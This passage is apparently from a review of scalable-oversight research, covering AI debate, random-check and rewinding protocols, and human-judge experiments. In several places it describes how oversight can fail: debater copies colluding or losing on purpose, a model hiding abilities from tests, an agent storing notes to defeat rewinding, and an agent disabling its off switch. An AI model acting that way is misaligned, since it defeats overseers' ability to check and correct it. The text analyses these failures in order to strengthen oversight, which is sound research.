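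If the verifier must accept true claims at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most one third, its chance of accepting must differ by at least a third between the case where the claim is true and the case where it is false. For 99 papers, the verifier must therefore read at least 33. The dishonest AI needs no more computing power than the honest one, so limiting its power doesn't help. This rules out the usual cryptographic methods, which are secure only against cheaters with limited computing power.

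A second theorem covers tasks in which the AI has to find a solution. The AI's messages must then be about as long as the solution, even if the verifier can ask many more than *t* questions. For example, a 100-bit message can take 2^100 forms, but there are 2^1000 possible solutions of 1,000 bits. The verifier would almost never ask about the right solution, whatever message it received.

A random oracle is an extreme model of a person. You can't predict its answer about paper 41 from its answer about paper 40, whereas a person who rejects one paper for using a bad method will reject others that use the same method. The proof depends on changing one answer and leaving the rest alone. As Barbara and colleagues point out, this doesn't work if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, because changing one answer would change almost all the others. Chen and colleagues have a protocol for such oracles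 in which the verifier asks only one question. It could work for a database, which a computer can convert into a polynomial, but nobody knows how to convert a person's judgement into one.

### When the opponent has to search too

A second debater can spare the judge most of this reading by pointing to the bad paper, but Bob first has to find it. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proved a limit that counts Bob's questions together with the judge's. Alice lays out a tree of claims *d* levels deep, and each branch ends in a different question about human judgement. Bob is honest and sees the whole tree. He can choose each question in the light of earlier answers and talk to Alice as much as he likes. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge need at least

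(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions to keep their chance of error down to ε.

The proof is easiest to follow for a single split. Suppose 66 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, so overturning the majority takes 17 changes. Bob has some chance of checking each of the 66, and if he checks *m* papers in total, these chances add up to at most *m*. If we pick 17 of the 66 at random, each paper has a 26% chance of being picked, so the chances for the 17 add up to at most 0.26*m* on average. At least one set of 17 must have a total no higher than this average. Changing the human verdict on only those 17 papers makes the conclusion false, but Bob has at most a 0.26*m* chance of noticing any difference.

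The 26% is 1/ρ. The general proof applies the same reasoning at each level, so the chance of noticing is at most *m*/ρ^d. The table applies this bound to three levels of splitting, with 970,299 claims at the bottom and a 5% chance of error.

| Form of every split | ρ | Fewest questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 support it and a majority is enough | 3.9 | 53 |
| 50 of 99 support it and a majority is enough | 50 | 112,500 |
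| All 99 support it and all are needed | 99 | 873,270 |

In the first row, the random checks designed by Li and colleagues would take about 175 debates, a little over three times the minimum. The limit applies to one tree, so Alice can avoid it if she finds a more stable argument for the same conclusion. The limit also holds only if the final questions are different, because if all the branches ended in the same question, one answer would settle everything.

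Doubly-efficient debate is still subject to this limit. Its judge asks at most one question, but Bob has to work through the whole tree himself, and Li and colleagues count that work. An AI that predicts human verdicts efficiently might manage a million predictions, using computing power instead of human time, but a tree with ten levels would have about 10^20 claims.

### Few bits of the debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol that lets a judge settle a debate by reading about 20 bits. They also defined the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the debate and the input together, to be sure of the right verdict. They proved that this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length for every problem that debate can settle efficiently.

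If every bit of the input matters, the number of bits the judge reads can't grow more slowly than the logarithm of the input's length. Suppose the judge reads 19 bits, choosing where to look next based on the earlier bits. Across all possible debates, the judge could look in at most 2^19 − 1, or 524,287, different places. If the input has a million bits, the judge would never look at almost half of them and wouldn't notice a change there. Reading 20 bits gives 1,048,575 possible places, just enough to cover the input.

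Letting the judge choose at random which places to read lowers the minimum by at most three bits, even if the judge is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take two inputs that differ in one bit and have different right answers. Alice argues as an honest debater would about the first input, and Bob does the same for the second. The transcript is the same whichever input is real, so the judge has to read that bit even when both debaters are perfect.

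For problems whose solutions are easy to check, nobody can yet prove that a judge ever needs much more than this minimum. Finding such a problem that needs six bits more than the minimum at every input length (26 bits for a million-bit input) would prove that a circuit for it needs at least eight logic gates per bit of input. That would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, where the best such proof so far gives about five.

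These small numbers are consistent with the limit that Li and colleagues proved, because the two results count different things. Bob needs only 20 bits to name one of 970,299 claims, but he may have to check hundreds of thousands of them before he knows which to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits the judge reads but not Bob's search, because they assume he has unlimited computing power. Their judge also follows a fixed, known procedure without consulting a person. They list debaters with limited computing power and questions of human judgement as open problems.

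### Differences the judge can't perceive

A judge can also read everything and still miss a difference. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of this from the single axiom that an agent's behaviour depends on an input only through how the agent perceives it. So if two inputs look identical to a judge, the judge must treat them the same way.

Suppose the judge can't tell paper 40, which misuses a statistical method, from paper 41, which uses it correctly. In any test, this judge has to accept the same answers for both papers, so an AI can pass whether or not it knows the difference. Now suppose the judge can tell a randomised trial from a survey, but the AI can't. The AI will give the same answer about both, so it must get one wrong if no answer is right for both.

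Tests can therefore show that an AI makes at least the distinctions its evaluator makes, but not that it makes no others. Mahran proves this with an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that input. No other test that the evaluator can mark gives more information about which distinctions the AI makes. Failing the echo test shows that the AI misses a distinction only if the AI was trying to pass. A developer who argues from tests alone that an AI lacks a dangerous ability must therefore assume that the AI cooperated.

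The theory is about distinctions, which are necessary for skill but don't guarantee it. For example, a program that can only copy its input can still pass the echo test. To be certain that the AI makes every distinction the evaluator makes, the evaluator would have to test every possible input, which is impossible for ordinary language. The theory also assumes that the AI carries no memory from one question to the next. Most of the results follow quickly from the axiom, and they don't measure how many important differences real judges miss.

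Whether debate helps depends on whether an opponent can change what the judge perceives. Paper 40 with Bob's objection is a different input from paper 40 alone, and the objection might let the judge see the error. But if a dishonest Bob can make an objection to paper 41 that looks just as good to the judge, the judge has to give both papers the same verdict, and one verdict will be wrong. Judges can't discover such a blind spot by themselves, because the two cases look identical to them when seen separately.

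One remedy is an evaluator that can perceive more. Harder test questions don't help, because they change what the AI shows and not what the evaluator can perceive. Nothing warns us when an evaluator perceives too little, either, because a pass looks the same whether or not the evaluator could have detected an error.

Another remedy is to combine evaluators who notice different things. A statistician might separate valid methods from invalid ones, and a doctor might separate important outcomes from trivial ones. Each sorts the papers into two groups, but together they can sort them into four. In Mahran's theory, another evaluator helps only by separating two inputs that nobody else in the group can tell apart, so a second statistician with the same training would add nothing. In practice, a second statistician could still catch the first one's careless mistakes, which the theory leaves out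 because it treats what each evaluator perceives as fixed.

The evaluator can also compare several sources, such as an AI's report and a system log that the AI can't change. If the AI reports running a test that the log doesn't record, the evaluator can reject the report. An AI that controls only one source can then mislead the evaluator only about differences that all the other sources miss. Like tests, tools that read an AI's internal states can reveal a difference, but they can't rule one out if they give the same reading for two different states.

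### When checking reveals the secret

Suppose a company wants to convince a partner that a drug molecule it has designed passes certain laboratory tests, without revealing the molecule's structure. For ordinary computations, a zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. But the partner can't ask a laboratory to test the molecule without supplying a sample, and anyone with a sample can work out the structure.

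Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that no protocol can check every claim of this kind without revealing something about the secret to the verifier, even if the verifier runs for much longer than the original computation. They again assume a single AI and a random oracle. The result also rules out a weaker kind of secrecy, in which the verifier may learn part of the secret but can't recover all of it or find another solution that would pass.

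The proof uses a table of random zeros and ones. For example, the table could have 20 columns, one for each laboratory test, and about a million rows (2^20), one for each possible molecule. A zero means that the molecule passes the test, and the AI claims to know a row that is all zeros. About 37% of such tables have no such row. In that case, a dishonest AI can pick any row and behave as an honest AI would if that row were all zeros.

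If the verifier never asks about that row, it sees the same messages and test results as it would if the claim were true. A reliable verifier must therefore ask about the row, so it has to know which molecule the row stands for. The verifier couldn't have found the molecule on its own, because the tables in the actual proof are far too large to search.

Debate can reduce the judge's work, but adding a second debater doesn't make secrecy possible. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the judge together act as a single verifier, and the same proof applies. Secrecy may still be possible in some real cases, because the proof relies on a table of random entries, whereas tests of similar molecules tend to give similar results.

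Digital signatures can get around this problem. Each time the laboratory tests a molecule, it signs a record of the question and the result. Anyone can check the signature, but only the laboratory can produce it. The AI then gives an ordinary zero-knowledge proof that it has a complete set of signed results supporting its claim. The partner never sees the results or contacts the laboratory. Chiesa and colleagues proved that this works for any oracle that signs its answers, given a standard cryptographic assumption. The partner has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to keep its signing key private.

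Signatures also avoid the limit that Barbara and colleagues proved, because the verifier doesn't have to ask the oracle anything. But someone must first answer every question in the computation. If an expert signs a verdict on each of the 99 papers, others can check the count quickly, but the expert still has to read all 99. Signatures save effort when many people need to check the same result, but they don't help when no expert has time to do the work once.

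### Limits on certifying safety in general

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proved that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever resist correction or shutdown. The proof uses the halting problem. For any program, we can build an agent that does nothing until the program finishes and then disables its own off switch. A perfect safety checker could tell whether this agent ever misbehaves, and therefore whether the program ever finishes, which no checker can do for every program. Nayebi shows that adding a protocol such as debate or iterated amplification doesn't remove the problem.

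This limit applies to verifying every possible agent over an unlimited time. Developers can still prove that a particular agent is safe, or build agents only from a class simple enough to analyse. Nayebi also suggests accepting a probability of safety instead of certainty, using several layers of protection, and checking behaviour over a fixed number of steps. Test runs of a fixed length can estimate how often an agent misbehaves, but they are poor at finding rare failures. If an agent misbehaves once in a million runs, 1,000 test runs have about a 99.9% chance of missing it.

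Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much people and AIs must communicate to agree on what they want. For *N* participants and *M* objectives, with an allowed disagreement of ε, the number of bits they need in the worst case is at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

This minimum holds even if all the participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. It doubles when the number of objectives doubles, and quadruples when the number of participants doubles. These increases are manageable for a short list of objectives, but not for one with a separate entry for each of an enormous number of situations. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small set of values. A related result is that limited samples will miss some rare but very harmful situations, so overseers should concentrate on cases where mistakes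 would be most dangerous instead of checking all cases equally.

### Which premise each way out drops

Each of these impossibility results depends on its premises, and each way around them replaces one premise with another.

| Way out | Premise it drops | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| A second debater | One AI presents the whole case | An opponent who can find the flaw, or an argument with a low ρ |
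| A conclusion that a few wrong answers can't overturn | Every answer matters | An argument with enough redundancy |
| A low-degree oracle | Answers to different questions are unrelated | A source of answers with a known mathematical structure |
| Signed answers | The verifier must ask a question to confirm its answer | A trusted signer who has already answered every question |
| Sharper or more varied evaluators | The evaluator's distinctions are fixed | Someone who can perceive the missing difference |
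| A time limit or a narrower class of agents | The guarantee covers every agent forever | Harm that appears within the limit, or agents simple enough to analyse |

Li and colleagues suggest two further possibilities. Since Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, a protocol might be able to use his ability to expose the limits of hers, but Li and colleagues don't know how to design one. The second possibility is to stop treating human judgement as a black box, but they think it implausible that methods like Shamir's could be adapted to it.

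If an AI model replaces the person as judge, its code is available. Chiesa and colleagues cite methods that can already prove that a language model produced a particular output, without revealing the model. Such a proof could show what the model judge would decide about paper 71 without anyone rerunning the judge. The proof wouldn't show that the decision was right, because the model may make mistakes that a person would have noticed.

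## Can the checking work if no AI can be trusted to tell the truth?

A second debater avoids several of these limits, but only if it reports the errors it finds. Chen and colleagues argue that debate therefore assumes too much. It needs two AIs with the right incentives and equal abilities, and Chen and colleagues worry most that one of the AIs has to be truthful. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, add that a truthful debater would mean the judge already had a powerful AI on their side. But oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any AI.

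Irving and colleagues think the game should produce honesty. Nobody tells either AI to lie, and the hope is that in every equilibrium both AIs tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In the digit experiment, they did make one debater honest and the other a liar, but only to test this claim. If the honest player beats every liar, an AI trained until it plays perfectly should end up honest.

### Honesty in the theorems

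The theorems partly support both sides. In the 2018 theorem, a debater with the right answer can always win. Bob can expose Alice's false count of 50 papers without caring about the truth, as long as he wants to win and knows which half of the list to dispute. "Honest" in these proofs describes a way of playing, which the theorem shows is the best one.

But the theorem doesn't cover a debate in which neither AI plays that way. If Bob accepts the count of 50, or disputes the wrong half, the judge gets the wrong answer. Later theorems have the same gap. In prover-estimator debate, for example, Bob always has a reply that removes any gain from lying, but he has to find and use it.

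Chen and colleagues are right that the verdict of a single debate is reliable only if one side argues honestly and well. But training might produce such a debater, as Irving and colleagues argue, without anyone assuming that it is truthful by nature. Their argument depends on training having found nearly perfect play. They hope that AIs close to perfect play would sometimes miss arguments but wouldn't mislead the judge on purpose, and they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

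### Collusion and shared blind spots

Alice and Bob also need opposing goals. Suppose they are copies of one model that prioritizes getting people to accept a false review over winning debates. Bob can then lose on purpose by not mentioning paper 71. In a zero-sum game his loss is Alice's gain, so their combined reward is the same whether or not he exposes the error.

AIs that remember past debates could also trade favours, with Bob letting Alice's lie pass today and Alice letting his pass tomorrow. Irving and colleagues answer that memory doesn't change the best way to play, because in a zero-sum game a player can't do better than to treat each debate separately. But the trade doesn't lower either one's average score, since each wins one debate and loses one, as two equally good honest debaters would on average. A copy that breaks the deal wins more often, so the reward should work against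 collusion during training, as long as some copies try breaking it, but not after training stops.

One suggestion is to let each debater read the other's activations, the numbers its neural network computes. A debater would then easily notice an intentional lie by its opponent, even if it couldn't refute it. But it would still have to report the lie, and if the debaters were copies of the same model and wanted to cooperate, this access would make it easier for them to coordinate.

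Copies can also fail without any intent to deceive. If Alice misreads paper 71, an identical copy is likely to misread it too, and then nobody objects. Suppose a model misreads one paper in ten. If a second model made independent mistakes at the same rate, both would misread the same paper about once in 100 papers. With an exact copy, both could misread the same paper ten times in 100.

If both debaters are the same network, they are equally able but have the same blind spots. Different networks might share fewer blind spots, but one might be stronger than the other.

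### One untrusted AI and random checks

Chen and colleagues use one AI instead of two. They assume that the task has a known procedure, such as "ask an expert about each paper and report whether a majority support the conclusion". The AI carries out the procedure, and the judge assumes that it may lie about anything. No protocol of this kind can work for every task, so they require the task to be robust. A task is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the expert's answers would not change the result.

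Suppose only 33 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, and Alice wants to report a majority. A majority is at least 50, so she has to misreport at least 17 papers. If the judge picks a paper at random and asks the expert about it, the judge has at least a 17% chance of catching her.

In general, a false result requires lies in more than a fraction ε of the answers. One random check therefore misses them with probability at most 1 − ε, and *k* checks all miss them with probability at most

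(1 − ε)^k ≤ e^(−εk).

Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, where ε is the share of answers that are false. This lowers the chance of missing every lie to e^(−2), or about 14%. If ε is 10%, that means 20 checks, and 44 checks would bring the chance below 1%. The number of checks needed is the same for a thousand answers or a hundred million, because only the share of false answers matters.

The judge has to know in advance that the task is robust. If 49 papers support the conclusion, a single lie creates a majority, and 20 random checks would miss that lie about 80% of the time.

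Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural condition when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes can overturn isn't very meaningful. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps less when a conclusion depends on every part being right. If all 99 papers must be sound and five people judge each one, a liar needs to change only three of the 495 answers, all about the same paper. Checking answers at random would find a changed one once in 165 tries on average, so asking one person about each paper would take fewer questions. The researchers leave open which real oversight tasks are robust enough for their method.

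### Keeping the AI to one story

Random checks work only if Alice reveals the same answers she used to reach her result. Otherwise she could base the result on a false list and then answer truthfully about whichever papers the judge picks. With 99 papers, she could hand over the whole list before the judge picks any, but with millions of answers the judge couldn't read it. The fastest protocol Chen and colleagues give for robust tasks has four steps.

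1. Alice carries out the procedure and records every question to the expert and every answer.
2. She uses a cryptographic hash function to compress the record into a short code, which she sends to the judge.
3. She gives a short cryptographic proof that she has a record matching the code and that it leads to her result.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them and shows that they match the code, and the judge puts the same questions to the expert.

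To change an entry after step 2, Alice would have to find a different record that fits the same code, which should be practically impossible. Step 3 saves the judge from redoing the rest of the work. It also stops Alice from asking the wrong questions, which matters when later questions depend on earlier answers.

This protocol is secure only against an AI that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues have another version that works even against an AI with unlimited computing power. In that version, Alice sends checksums, which are short summaries designed so that no two records close to the true one share the same summary. However, the judge's work then grows with the length of the task.

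Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should rely on cryptographic assumptions now that AI is challenging them. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation has a computer-checked proof. Another team's algorithm relies on that result to solve the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography faster, at least in theory.

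### Rewinding

Their alternative requires the judge to control the computer that the AI runs on. The judge can then save the AI's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. Cross-examination already used saved copies of a debater to expose contradictions, and here saved copies replace the cryptographic code.

Alice finishes her record and keeps it in memory. The judge saves her state at that moment and restores it before every question. When she answers about paper 71, she can't know whether the judge has also asked about paper 40, so she can't adjust one answer to fit the other. As long as the saved state includes any random numbers she uses, it determines her answer to each possible question, so she is no better off than if she had written all the answers down beforehand.

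Alice also stores the record in an error-correcting code, which makes the encoded versions of any two different records differ in many places. This lets the judge check her working by reading only a few places. The number of questions to the expert is still proportional to 1/ε, but the method uses no cryptography and works however much computing power Alice has.

A judge could also question two AIs that can't communicate, as police question suspects in separate rooms. In the standard version, the first AI answers all the judge's questions and the second answers just one of them, picked at random, so the judge can compare only one pair of answers. If the judge asks 80 questions and rewinding would expose a liar two thirds of the time, questioning two AIs guarantees only a 1 in 120 chance of doing so.

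Guan and colleagues warn that rewinding fails if the AI can store anything outside the saved state. An AI agent that can write to a file or post on a website could leave itself a note about earlier questions. Even a clock could be a problem, because the AI could use it to give different answers at different times.

### The cost on a digit task

Guan and colleagues measured how much computation their method needs on a task based on the 2018 digit experiment. They trained the same kind of judge network, which guesses a digit from six pixels. The task is to show this network many random six-pixel views of one picture and report whether most of its guesses are a particular digit, such as 5. They varied the number of views from 256 to about 67 million (2^26) and kept the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion.

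The judge's median number of queries to the network was between 74 and 80 at every size, and usually about 76. The formula for random checks explains why this number hardly changes. In a typical picture, about 31% of the guesses would have to change to alter the result, so the chance that 76 random checks would miss every change is 0.69^76, or less than one in a trillion. At the largest size, the judge's computation took 12% as long as doing the whole task directly, while the prover's took about 59 times as long. The network's guesses came from a lookup table, so a slower source of answers would make the judge's saving larger.

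The researchers point out that the judge didn't need a prover for this task, because sampling about as many views at random would have been enough to estimate the majority. The protocol is meant for tasks that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier ones, and this task did neither. The researchers also selected pictures for which the result was robust, and they ignored the resources needed to save and restore the prover. The prover was an ordinary program that followed the rules, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method would catch a language model that lies.

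### When the person checks wrongly

In all these protocols, the expert's answers are correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead study a person who questions a language model and may carry out a check wrongly. In their example, a conference organiser checks a model's claim that the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement the schedule must meet, then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, the check on those two sessions should fail whatever the model's answers are.

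Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most *q*, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least *c*. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim if it fails a single check. They accept it once it has passed enough checks that a false claim would pass them all no more than, say, 5% of the time. This limit holds no matter how the model lies. The model's honesty matters only for getting true claims accepted, since a true claim may fail a check if the model gives unusable answers or the person makes a mistake.

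More checks catch more false claims, but they also give the person checking more chances to reject a true one by mistake. If a schedule has 100 requirements and one conflict, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the conflict. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a person performs 90% of checks correctly, acceptance requires more than 300 passed checks. The formula gives 332, and the chance of performing all 332 correctly is practically zero. Even at 99.9% reliability, the person would need 299 passes, which would take longer than checking all 100 requirements once, and would have only a 74% chance of making no mistakes.

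Random checks are more useful when each one has a good chance of exposing any error. For example, a quick random test can check the product of two large tables of numbers, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare running five of these tests with redoing the whole multiplication, for the same total effort.

| Method | Highest chance of accepting a wrong result | Lowest chance of accepting a right result |
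|---|---|---|
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Redoing the multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |

If the person wants these figures to be at most 5% and at least 90%, only the quick tests qualify. But the figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each method is. The full multiplication also qualified when the researchers halved its assumed demand.

Zhang and colleagues haven't tested how reliably people perform such checks. In their simulations, a language model took the person's place and chose its own questions, without the random checks that the guarantee requires. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers and 67% of its right ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge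 to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

### A procedure known in advance

All these methods require someone to decide beforehand what counts as a proper check of the claim. Chen and colleagues give the judge a full description of the task in which only the expert's answers are unknown, and they leave tasks that people don't know how to do as an open problem. The organiser in the scheduling example needs a complete list of requirements, and Zhang and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only the formal statement of the claim.

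If the procedure for reviewing the 99 papers doesn't include checking for duplicates, Alice can follow it perfectly and still prove a misleading result. In an ordinary debate, Bob could point out that two of the papers report the same study, even if the judge had never thought to ask. A single AI has no opponent to do this. Doubly-efficient debate includes Bob, but it still fixes the procedure in advance, so he can object only to how Alice followed it.

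## When do human judges reach the right verdict?

In most of the theorems, a person's answer is correct by definition. Experiments with people test whether a judge who hears both sides picks the right answer.

In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not help people answer questions from QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They tested one-turn debates in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and two-turn debates in a sequel. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that these debates were short and gave only limited access to the information.

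### Debates about a hidden story

In 2023 Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judge altogether. The debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show the judge short quotes, which the system verified. Michael said in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the team had hired half of New York University's debate team to get skilled debaters. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time. Their confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy. Many of the errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, as Zhang and colleagues point out, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

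In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters and collected 6,476 human judgements across their experiments. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo, 76% with a single consultant and 60% with no help. Debate stayed ahead when the researchers counted only verdicts above a given confidence level, whatever level they chose. Judges did worse when the debaters were weaker models. The team read the debates that judges got wrong and attributed two thirds of the errors to bad quotes chosen by the debater arguing for the correct answer.

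This design favours debate because the judge lacks only information. Anyone with time to read the story could answer the question, so one good quote can settle it, and certification stops a dishonest debater from inventing one. The judge is in the same position as the one who had to read only paper 71 out of 99. The results are good evidence about errors hidden by length, but much weaker evidence about errors a judge would miss even while looking at the right page. This limit matters because a very capable AI would have advantages over the judge in reasoning as well as in what it had read.

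The forum post *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes an attempt to test judges who lacked expertise. People with no programming experience tried to decide which of two outputs a function would produce, with help from either two debating models or a single consultant. The team dropped the project in that form after two pilots.

### Claims on which people already disagree

The judges in the story experiments began with no strong opinion, and Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on ideologically charged questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. From 650 candidates they chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics.

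In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing scientific sources. The judge could question either copy. In the consultancies, a single copy argued for an assigned answer. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
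| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its lead over consultancy was large among mainstream judges, but small enough to be due to chance among sceptics.

The mainstream judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15.5% of sessions under both methods. But they gave up a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. The opponent helped these judges mainly by protecting them from a bad adviser.

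A consultant arguing without an opponent was very persuasive. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started out right switched to it in 71 of 140 sessions (51%). Judges who had started out wrong switched about 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer. Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but the difference was far too small to make them safe to rely on.

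### When the AI is usually right

When an AI chooses its own answers and is usually right, a judge can score well just by agreeing with it. This may explain some of the gains in a 2022 experiment without debate, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On exam questions that test factual knowledge, people who ended up right had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who ended up wrong (5.6), and people who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

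Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 questions out of 100 and accepts the model's answers to the rest, about 70% of which are right. Together they score about 76%, although the person found no faults in what the model said. The benefit disappears once the model knows everything the person does. The evidence for this strategy is indirect, since long conversations may only mean that the questions were hard. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for questions about long stories, where people couldn't have known the answer beforehand.

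They then ran two experiments on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, which they chose because few participants would know much about them. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which had got exactly three of the four right when asked directly. Before chatting with the model, half of them also read a one-turn debate with one argument for each answer.

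In a study by Recchia and colleagues, people scored 55% unaided, 69% after chatting with the model and 73% if they had also read the two arguments. The model scored 75% by itself. The arguments had no significant overall benefit, but people who read them did better on the questions the model had got wrong. They also accepted the model's answer less readily. The average shift would move someone who thought the model's answer 50% likely to about 74% if they had read the arguments and 83% if they hadn't.

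In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. One group also received a list of points to look up, written by the same model.

The list of suggested points didn't help, as people scored 73% with it and 74% without it. Ten others who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to be useful, so this result is weak evidence of what better guidance could do.

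Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and even when they could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. An AI's answer usually contains several true claims, so a person may confirm one of them and take it as support for the conclusion when the error is elsewhere.

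The same bias could affect a debate if the judge knows which side the AI would take when asked directly. For example, a judge deciding whether a generally impressive model is trustworthy can guess what the model would say about itself. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing debate with a baseline in which the AI chooses its own answer. In 2025 they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten that baseline.

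### Judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues measured what people believed before the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific topics that most people know little about, and recruited judges online. Each judge first chose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. About half chose correctly, and the researchers removed responses at random to even out any uneven splits. The judge then chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Comparing the choices before and after the debate separates its effect from what the judge already knew.

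The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The debater defending the false specific statement also had to defend the false general one. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, one side cited Concorde as proof that a ban on supersonic flights had hurt a real market. The other side replied that there was no reliable supersonic airliner to ban.

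| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41%) | 53 (58%) | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51%) | 39 (49%) | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

The final score after debate is unimpressive, since guessing would have given about 46 right answers out of 92. Judges' changes of mind are better evidence of debate's effect. After debate, they corrected 35% of their wrong answers and switched away from only 11% of their right ones, whereas after consultancy they switched in both directions about equally. Consultancy also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate.

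People with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20% to 44% correct, but more than half still chose the false statement after reading the debate. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different point on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which may have been luck.

These results seem to conflict with those of Rahman and colleagues, who report the largest benefit for people with mainstream beliefs. But they compared debate with consultancy, which had made their mainstream judges worse. Debate itself improved both of their groups by the same amount. In the 2026 study, each false specific statement followed from the false general belief, so people who held that belief started at 20% and had much more room to improve. The COVID-19 sceptics started at 62%, because their general outlook didn't determine their answers to most of the claims.

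### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues also combined judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65%. Discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63% before groups of two to four people talked a debate over in a chat room and 62% afterward.

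Voting exaggerates whichever way the judges already lean. If three independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority vote is right 35% of the time. After a debate, the vote was right 83% of the time in groups where most members had started with the correct general belief, and 42% of the time in groups where most had started with the wrong one.

The other arm of the study used language models as judges, and they gained much less than people did. Five commercial models already chose correctly between 85% and 93% of the time, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate significantly improved accuracy only for GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, a drop almost certainly too large to be chance.

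The researchers also instructed models to hold one of the general beliefs. When told to hold the false one, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. This may be partly because the model was following its instructions, which were to answer from its assigned viewpoint but also to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges with the correct general belief gave up a right answer 26% of the time, while outvoted judges with the false belief gave up a wrong answer 18% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 19% and 26%.

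### Why the experiments disagree

The table gives people's accuracy in four of the studies that compared debate with some other kind of AI help.

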